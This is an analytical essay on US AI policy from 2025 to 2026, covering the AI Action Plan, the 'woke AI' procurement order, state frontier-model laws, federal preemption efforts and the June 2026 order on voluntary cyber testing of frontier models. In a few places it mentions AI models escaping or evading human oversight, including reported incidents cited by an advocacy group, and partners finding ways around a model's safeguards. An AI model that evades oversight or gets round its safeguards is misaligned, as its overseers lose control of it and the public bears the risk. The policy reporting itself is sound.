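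The instruction to NIST does not mention bias, so NIST could keep advice on measuring whether a system makes more errors with one group than another. An employee trying to satisfy the White House might still cut that advice. According to IAPP, many of the organizations that commented had praised the framework as a workable standard and wanted the government to keep it.

The plan addresses one other harm to individuals, malicious deepfakes, which it describes as a risk apparent to many Americans. It mentions the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump had already signed and which targets sexually explicit deepfakes. It also proposes ways for NIST and the Justice Department to help courts recognize fabricated evidence.

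### What has no new place

The plan's largest omission is a disclosure requirement for AI developers, such as the reporting requirement in the Biden order. The plan proposes that agencies help companies protect their technology from spies and hackers, but it does not require companies to tell the government or the public how they manage risks. It also leaves the decision to publish a model's weights, which lets anyone download and modify the model, "fundamentally up to the developer".

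The plan also does not address discrimination by private users of AI, such as landlords, lenders and employers. It may reduce enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. It recommends reviewing the FTC investigations begun under Biden and changing any past orders and settlements that "unduly burden AI innovation". IAPP found the proposal to change past orders and settlements especially surprising, because revising a consent order is a complex process that involves the courts. States could not easily provide these protections instead, because the White House also wanted agencies to limit some funding to states with burdensome AI rules.

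IAPP compared the plan with 755 comments, mostly from organizations, and found three common requests missing: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI. Trump discussed copyright when he announced the plan, arguing that enforcement should not hold back innovation. The omission of a privacy law is less significant because the plan proposes no legislation.

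The White House left one opening for regulation by recommending that regulators "explore the use of evaluations in their application of existing law" and that NIST publish guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI. A medical regulator, for example, could use such tests to decide whether a diagnostic product meets existing standards. A defender of the plan could say that testing should come before new rules, because the science of testing AI is young and rules based on poor tests would burden companies without protecting anyone. Anthropic had argued in March that the government needed evidence before it could decide on mandatory testing. Critics can answer that the companies hold much of that evidence, and that the government may not learn enough to decide unless they are required to disclose it.

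### The order on "woke AI" and its two companions

The same day, Trump signed *Executive Order 14319* (The White House, 2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It defined ideological bias, which his January order had not done. It singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it defines to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often different groups appear in a model's output, and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", using a word that Kamala Harris had applied two years earlier to the harm AI could do to people.

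The order gives three examples without naming the models or their makers. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in images. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

From then on, agencies were to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accurate answers to factual questions and an admission of uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order applies only to government purchases, and in it Trump wrote that Washington should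 be reluctant to regulate how privately sold AI models work. In Paris, Vance had left open how a government committed to light regulation would get unbiased AI. The order partly answers that question by using the government's position as a customer.

At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). IAPP reported that few of the organizations that commented on the plan had made the issue a priority. Experts interviewed for Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) worried about effects beyond the government. The article noted that federal purchasing is large enough to influence the whole industry, and that a developer may prefer to change a model for everyone rather than maintain a separate version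 for agencies.

The examples support the first principle better than the second. A historical image with the wrong people in it is inaccurate, whatever the developer's politics, and a model that grants a request for one race but refuses it for another treats people unequally. The order's definition of DEI includes discrimination on the basis of race or sex, but it also covers subjects on which a truthful answer may be controversial. If a user asks why employers call back some applicants less often than others, an accurate summary of the research might have to mention unconscious bias, if only to report that scholars disagree about it. The order does not explain how to distinguish such a summary from an ideological judgment.

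The budget office largely avoided that problem when it wrote the detailed rules. They were due within 120 days, and came out three weeks late, on December 11, 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, did not ask agencies to judge a model's opinions one by one. Instead, agencies must ask each supplier for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
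- a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers training, known risks and test scores;
- resources to help people use the product properly;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

For uses that need more scrutiny, agencies can also ask about content filters, bias test results, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. One suggested test compares a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. Researchers test for racial discrimination in a similar way, changing only a name or a description of a person. Vought also restated the neutrality principle without the order's phrase "such as DEI", so his version applies just as readily to a model with a conservative slant.

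The rules require contracts to let an agency cancel if a supplier refuses to correct a violation, and under the order the supplier then pays to remove the system. The rules also restore a little of the transparency that ended in January 2025, because a model card often describes "identified risks and mitigations". But agencies receive this information only as buyers, the minimum required disclosure is mostly documents that developers already write, and nobody has to publish it. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

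Trump signed two other orders that day. Executive Order 14318 directed agencies to speed up permits for data centers and their power supplies, and Executive Order 14320 created the American AI Exports Program.

### Why people concerned with safety welcomed the plan

Many of the plan's recommendations matched what people working on AI safety had asked for. IFP's analysis of the comments lists requests for DARPA funding to make models more robust and easier to explain, for standard tests of dangerous capabilities, and for a well-funded center of government experts. The White House adopted the first two and gave CAISI a part in much of the security work, but didn't promise it more money. Although the administration had mocked "hand-wringing about safety," its plan proposed a larger research effort on controlling AI than the Biden order had less than two years earlier.

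Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, published the same day, called the emphasis on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent". It also praised the research on interpretability, control and robustness, and welcomed CAISI's continued evaluation of frontier models. It described the plan as "strengthening safety testing", a phrase that does not appear in the plan. Anthropic had asked for much of what it praised in March, and already had a testing agreement with CAISI.

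Anthropic's main criticism concerned disclosure. It wanted a national standard requiring leading developers to report publicly on their safety tests and on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic had recently released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against misuse for weapons, which it took as evidence that safeguards need not slow innovation. The release shows that a large, well-funded company can afford precautions it designed itself, but it is weaker evidence about what a legal requirement would cost a smaller company.

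Anthropic also saw a conflict between the plan and the administration's conduct. The plan calls for denying advanced computing power to adversaries, but the administration had just reversed its policy to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The H20 is slower than the best chips at training models, but its high memory bandwidth lets it move data quickly, which is important for running them. Newer models improve their answers by doing more computation on each task, so Anthropic argued that the chip would relieve a serious shortage of computing power in China. The company competes with Chinese developers and had a commercial interest in the export controls, though this does not make its technical argument wrong.

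### What agencies had carried out by August 2026

Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) compared all 103 recommendations with the public record as of August 27, 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

"Completed" here means that an agency had produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a program, whether or not the program had achieved its purpose. The auditors found the most progress where a department could act by issuing a document, and the least where it needed construction, money from Congress or the cooperation of others.

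Model evaluation had advanced furthest of the safety-related recommendations. CAISI had published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With Britain's AI Security Institute, it had also published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of another, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center considered this a working evaluation program but found no public record of how agencies used the results when buying software or protecting infrastructure.

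Biosecurity had advanced much less. The auditors found no government-wide replacement for the 2024 framework with the enforcement that the White House had requested, and no OSTP system for sharing information about suspicious customers. Some of this work may be secret. For now, laboratories still rely on their suppliers' own attestations, a practice the plan had set out to end. The audit's published account does not cover the DARPA program on interpretability and control or the changes to incident response.

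In August 2026, more than a year after being instructed to remove the unwanted terms from its risk framework, NIST had not finished. The online edition of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. Work on the rules on ideological bias went faster. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and on May 8 the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) gave its contracting officers instructions for applying the rules.

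Outside safety, agencies had launched many programs but had few measurable results so far. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* lists USAi, a service that lets civilian agencies test AI tools, and GenAI.mil, a military equivalent that the Pentagon said had passed 1.5 million users. The export program had received 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named any of the packages it would support. Two data center projects had entered a federal process for coordinating permits. The Wilson Center found no completed data center or added power capacity that it could attribute to the plan, and blamed this more on the general difficulty of building infrastructure in America than on the administration.

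The government also acted in ways the plan had not proposed. In June 2026, it temporarily restricted foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards, according to the Wilson Center. The plan had recommended export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but had presented American models as products to sell abroad. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) said that rapid advances in cyber and autonomous capabilities had made the plan's emphasis on national security look prescient, but that the White House's response to security vulnerabilities had "veered from that policy document" and left markets uncertain.

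## "Dominance" as an argument against state AI laws

After January 2025, federal law no longer required developers of frontier models to disclose how they managed risks. States could still require disclosure, and by the end of the year California and New York had done so. The administration argued that state AI laws threatened American dominance, and it sought preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. A valid federal statute or regulation overrides a state law that conflicts with it, but a president's statement of policy does not. Trump has had such a policy since his first week back in office, but as of December 2026, Congress has not passed a statute to support it.

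### The moratorium and the funding warning

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote this moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, partly because the rules for budget bills exclude provisions that have little to do with spending or taxes. Seventeen Republican governors objected, as did state attorneys general from both parties. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly accepted a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and performers' likenesses, then decided the exceptions were too weak. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium.

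The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. Still, they had argued throughout that state laws would help China win the AI race, and had not persuaded enough Republicans who cared about child protection or their own states' powers.

Three weeks later, the White House's Action Plan made a milder recommendation, that agencies with discretionary AI funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. The plan also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation, but gave no test for identifying them.

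### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, its law on frontier models, on September 29, 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Biden order, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its main requirements are:

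- large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model;
- they must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- they may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic dangers.

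SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The listed causes include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. The law therefore covers misuse and loss of control, but not discrimination. It does not require developers to seek approval before releasing a model.

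New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, then signed it in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Illinois then passed a law that also requires an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. The bill won nearly unanimous support, according to the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026).

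These laws restored part of what ended with the Biden order, and they require companies to publish some information they had previously given only to the government. They also have some support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

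### Sacks and Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, responded on X to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described being deeply afraid of where AI might lead. Sacks wrote that Anthropic, which had publicly endorsed SB 53, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or company bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Vance had made the same argument about incumbents in general.

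Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He wrote that harming startups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic preferred a national standard but had supported the California law because Congress had not passed one. He also listed areas of agreement with the administration, including much of the Action Plan.

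The revenue threshold is a good answer to the charge about startups, because a law that mainly burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals gives them little protection from small ones. It is a weaker answer to the broader suspicion of self-interest, because Anthropic already published a framework of the kind SB 53 requires, so compliance took little extra effort, and a company may favor a modest rule to prevent a stricter one. A year later, Hashim (2026) made a similar criticism from the opposite side in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, arguing that a leaked draft of a federal bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was weaker than the leading House bill and put the company's business interests first.

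### Executive Order 14365

A draft order against state AI laws leaked on November 19, 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation*, 2025). In early December, Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Trump signed the order on December 11, and it appeared in the Federal Register (2025) as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence".

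In Section 1, Trump wrote that "pursuant to" Executive Order 14179 he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". The revocation came in an earlier order, so this repeated the mistake in the January fact sheet. Trump then described a race with adversaries for "supremacy" and made three complaints about state laws: that fifty different sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for startups; that states increasingly make companies build ideological bias into models; and that some states regulate beyond their borders. His only example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination".

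Section 2 of the December order repeats the January goal of global AI dominance. Trump dropped the purposes he had given in January, including national security, and instead said how to achieve dominance, "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". An official defending a state's safety law could have used the January sentence to argue that the law served national security. Under the December sentence, the official would have to argue that the law was a minimal burden, and the order includes no way to measure that.

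Section 3 directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state laws inconsistent with this policy. The attorney general did so on January 9, 2026. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the memorandum creating it, quotes the dominance sentence as the reason. "Dominance" helps the department choose which laws to challenge, but a court would not strike down a law for being inconsistent with a president's goals, so the order lists legal grounds separately. Task force lawyers can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

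The argument about interstate commerce became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The pork producers had argued that the law was invalid because it would change farming in other states, but the Court ruled that such effects alone do not make a state law invalid.

Section 4 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The first category fits the administration's complaint about Colorado, and the second could cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are mainly disclosure laws.

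Under Section 5, states with laws on the list would lose access to "non-deployment" funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created BEAD to bring high-speed internet to places without it, and non-deployment funds are for purposes other than building networks. Agencies were also to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it had the money, though the state would not have to repeal the law. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted to remove a similar link to broadband money that Cruz had proposed. The order applies the BEAD condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", and Congress had never made state AI laws a condition of the program.

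Two more sections directed federal agencies to look for federal rules that could override state ones. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the Commerce list. This is the closest the order comes to a federal replacement for the state frontier laws, though it is doubtful that a communications regulator has authority over AI models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws. The reasoning is that if a state makes a company change a model's truthful answers, obeying the state means deceiving customers, which federal law forbids.

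Section 8 asks for draft legislation and lists subjects on which the draft should not preempt state law: "child safety protections", most rules on data center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Officials can add other topics later. These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation and do not limit which laws the task force can challenge. The word "safety" appears in the order only in the phrase about protecting children, a goal that had broad support in both parties. The order does not mention the dangers of frontier models.

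### Colorado, Minnesota and the broadband money

The Justice Department first acted against Colorado, whose 2024 law aimed to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and medical care. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to stop the law, and the department joined the case in April 2026. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its civil rights division, said that laws making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" were illegal, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the department objected to the law's exemption for AI used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which it considered an unjustified license to treat people differently by race and other protected traits. This argument had little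 to do with innovation or interstate commerce.

Trump's claim that the law might force models to produce "false results" has some basis. If a lender's model predicts defaults accurately but rejects one racial group more often, adjusting the scores to reduce the gap may make them less accurate. But the order doesn't address gaps that arise because a model makes more mistakes about one group, where correcting the mistakes would make the results more accurate.

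No court decided the question. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a motion to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it.

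The FTC proposed its policy statement on July 1, nearly four months after Trump's deadline. The commissioners used the Colorado law as their example. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed it. EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". A policy statement only announces how an agency reads a statute, and courts can read the statute differently.

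In August the Justice Department supported xAI in a second case, against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which creates realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). xAI argued that the ban violated free speech. The administration had said publicly that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children, and Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act against sexual deepfakes. These positions may be consistent, because the act restricts publishing images, while Minnesota banned the technology that makes them.

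On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the Minnesota law. xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge also found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", as quoted in Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI appealed. The ruling was a defeat for the administration's side, but it did not test the administration's main theories because xAI had not relied on interstate commerce or federal preemption.

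The threat to funding has probably had more practical effect than the lawsuits. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department postponed its guidance on $21 billion in broadband money, including which states might be ineligible, shortly before it was due in March 2026. News From The States' *Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding* reports that New Mexico was still waiting for $293 million, about 43 percent of its BEAD funding. The state wanted to spend the money on workforce training and on connecting schools and libraries. A state in that position has a reason to avoid new AI laws even if the government never formally denies it funding.

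Nevertheless, state legislators, some of them Republican, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Associated Press. In November the Justice Department created another task force, to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement against the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The only job of the task force formed in January was to fight state laws.

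### The case for a single national rule

On March 20, 2026, the administration published the recommendations that Section 8 had called for. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is four pages long. Sacks prepared it with Michael Kratsios, and his term as a special adviser expired a few days later, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). It asks Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" or run contrary to the strategy for "global AI dominance". States would keep laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, along with zoning and rules for their own use of AI. They could not:

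- regulate AI development;
- unduly burden people's use of AI for activities that are legal without it;
- penalize developers when someone else breaks the law using their models.

The most familiar argument for a national rule is cost. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, wanted a federal framework to replace the "growing patchwork of state laws" without imposing heavy rules in advance. The White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon". A company that trains a model in one state usually offers it in all of them and is unlikely to build fifty versions, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for the whole country, including people who can't vote there. States also have no intelligence agencies and little experience with foreign threats, which matter for judging the risks of frontier models.

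The cost argument is weaker against frontier laws than against other state laws. California's SB 53 largely exempts startups, and New York and Illinois built on its approach, so large developers face three similar sets of duties. Rules on hiring tools or chatbots differ more between states and can affect small firms.

The main objection is that there was no federal safety rule to replace the state ones. Trump had acknowledged this in December, when he justified action against state laws "until such a national standard exists". The March framework would not have created one for frontier models. It calls for national security agencies to have the expertise to understand such models and to make plans to mitigate "potential concerns", but does not propose that developers test their models, publish safety plans or report incidents. It also recommends that Congress not create a new regulator. The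 word "safety" does not appear in it, even in the section on children, which refers to protecting them instead.

Newsom's office accused Trump of trying to "gut laws in California that keep our residents safe", according to the Daily Herald. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* found the framework "thin on details". The framework's defenders can answer that existing regulators and general laws would still apply, but those mostly punish harm after it happens, which is of limited use against a biological attack.

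Some supporters of the administration's approach differ on which AI rules are acceptable. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wants national legislation to distinguish "child safety and transparency" from Colorado's "ideological mandates". On that view, Congress could override anti-discrimination rules like Colorado's and still adopt much of SB 53 as national law.

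### Congress in December 2026

Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the moratorium, released a draft "Trump America AI Act" two days before the White House framework. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally followed the administration's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks in exchange for a three-year ban on state regulation of model development (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

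They introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and barred states from imposing additional duties on developers in those areas. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He used American leadership to support a bill that would create safety requirements, although the administration had used it as a reason to remove such requirements.

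Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked Senate leaders not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. They wanted binding federal rules that states could exceed, and cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight.

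Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, published on November 19, would preempt only less protective state laws. Two other proposals followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Distinctive provision |
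|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organizations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government-set safety standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and it is still a discussion draft. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version of their bill. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the prospects for bills that protect state laws. Any of the three would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

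## The June 2026 order on testing frontier models

In January 2025 Trump ended the rule that required AI companies to give the government their safety test results. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invited the companies to give the government their models before release. The order does not contain the word "safety", although the public radio outlet NHPR used the word in the headline of its report, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

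### What prompted the order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of companies through a program called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Defenders can use that ability to repair flaws before criminals use it to break in. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the danger, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

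Bessent took Anthropic's warning seriously even though officials had reasons to dismiss it, which suggests that he had better grounds than the company's word. AI companies have a commercial interest in describing their products as powerful, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

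Mythos also weakened the administration's argument that safety policy dealt with speculative risks, because it found real flaws in widely used software. That is about as strong as evidence of a risk can be before an attack. Even David Sacks, by then a former adviser, accepted that the concerns about Mythos were legitimate, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order*, an AFP report in The Standard.

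The first response came on May 5, when CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios called this a "sharp change" from the earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. Two weeks later the announcement was no longer on the Commerce Department's website, according to Gold and Holmes's CNN report *White House postpones executive order on AI*.

### The May draft

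Officials considered a mandatory review of advanced models but backed away from it in early May, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that by May 8 they were working on a draft that would not require companies to seek government approval. Several departments spent weeks negotiating the language and briefed the leading developers on it. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support, according to Fortune (2026).

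The draft leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. Under the draft, a developer could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 90 days before releasing it to anyone else, though some companies wanted 14 days.

The length of the window matters because a company that takes part may ship later than a competitor that does not. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day window, reviews of all six would have overlapped, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI had the staff for that. They still thought the security benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

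Trump was to sign the order in the Oval Office on May 21, with technology executives around him. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already on their way. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He said the order "could've been a blocker". The draft included a promise to enhance "our global AI dominance", so its drafters claimed to share the goal for which Trump rejected it.

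The objections came largely from Sacks, who argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary process might become mandatory. In Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), a source said that the order was "just something doomers wanted" and that Trump "just hates regulation". An industry source questioned why the Treasury would lead work on software flaws, when NIST and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, usually handle it.

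Tech Policy Press pointed out that the draft did not fit Trump's description of it as a blocker, since it did not legally require companies to submit anything. Sacks was concerned about what might follow, which the draft could not determine because a president can replace one order with another.

Accounts of who changed Trump's mind conflict. The Washington Post named Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk called this false and said he had spoken to Trump only after the decision, and Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Axios reported that all three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The evidence for Sacks's part is stronger, because officials confirmed it to several news organizations. Semafor reported that the objectors also found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

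Part of Trump's coalition was pressing in the other direction. Days before the planned signing, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to go further than the draft and require testing of advanced models.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump signed the order twelve days after cancelling the signing ceremony, and did not hold another. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, with reviving the order alongside Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Executives at some of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models would only become more powerful. Trump approved the order on the night of June 1, once he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window.

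The signed order matches the leaked draft almost word for word. The one substantial change is that the window was cut from 90 days to 30. Aides also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the lead agencies must consult; the draft had named only the director of NIST. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico as calling the shorter window the industry's "latest victory", although it was still twice as long as some companies had asked for.

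The order also cleared the way for diplomacy with China. According to WIRED, Bessent had been waiting for the administration to settle its domestic policy before exploring talks about a similar framework for advanced AI.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump opens the order by attributing American leadership in AI to the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He then writes that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations". He had not acknowledged in either of his January 2025 orders that greater AI capability could create problems of its own.

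Most of the order concerns the government's defenses. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. CISA was to help state governments and small operators of essential services, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get better security tools. The Attorney General was to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Section 3 deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a testing process, which works as follows:

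1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks, meaning secret standard tests, of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA, the military's electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
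4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to the trusted partners, which comes before its public release. A company that follows every step could therefore wait longer than 30 days before selling the model to the public. Many news reports instead described the 30 days as a period before public release.

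The Treasury was also to work with the AI industry and infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. Its members would coordinate their searches, confirm which reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs to make and distribute first. Coordination would help because companies that scan the same software with models like Mythos will report many of the same flaws, and the people who maintain it may not be able to fix them all at once. Participation is voluntary here too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget.

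Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits what officials can do under Section 3, but it does not remove their powers under other laws, such as export controls, or stop Congress from requiring a license.

### Comparison with the Biden order

The table compares Section 3 with the reporting duty in the Biden order.

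| Feature | Biden order, Section 4.2 | Executive Order 14409, Section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and the company's own test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
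| Lead agencies | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA; Commerce consulted |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required |

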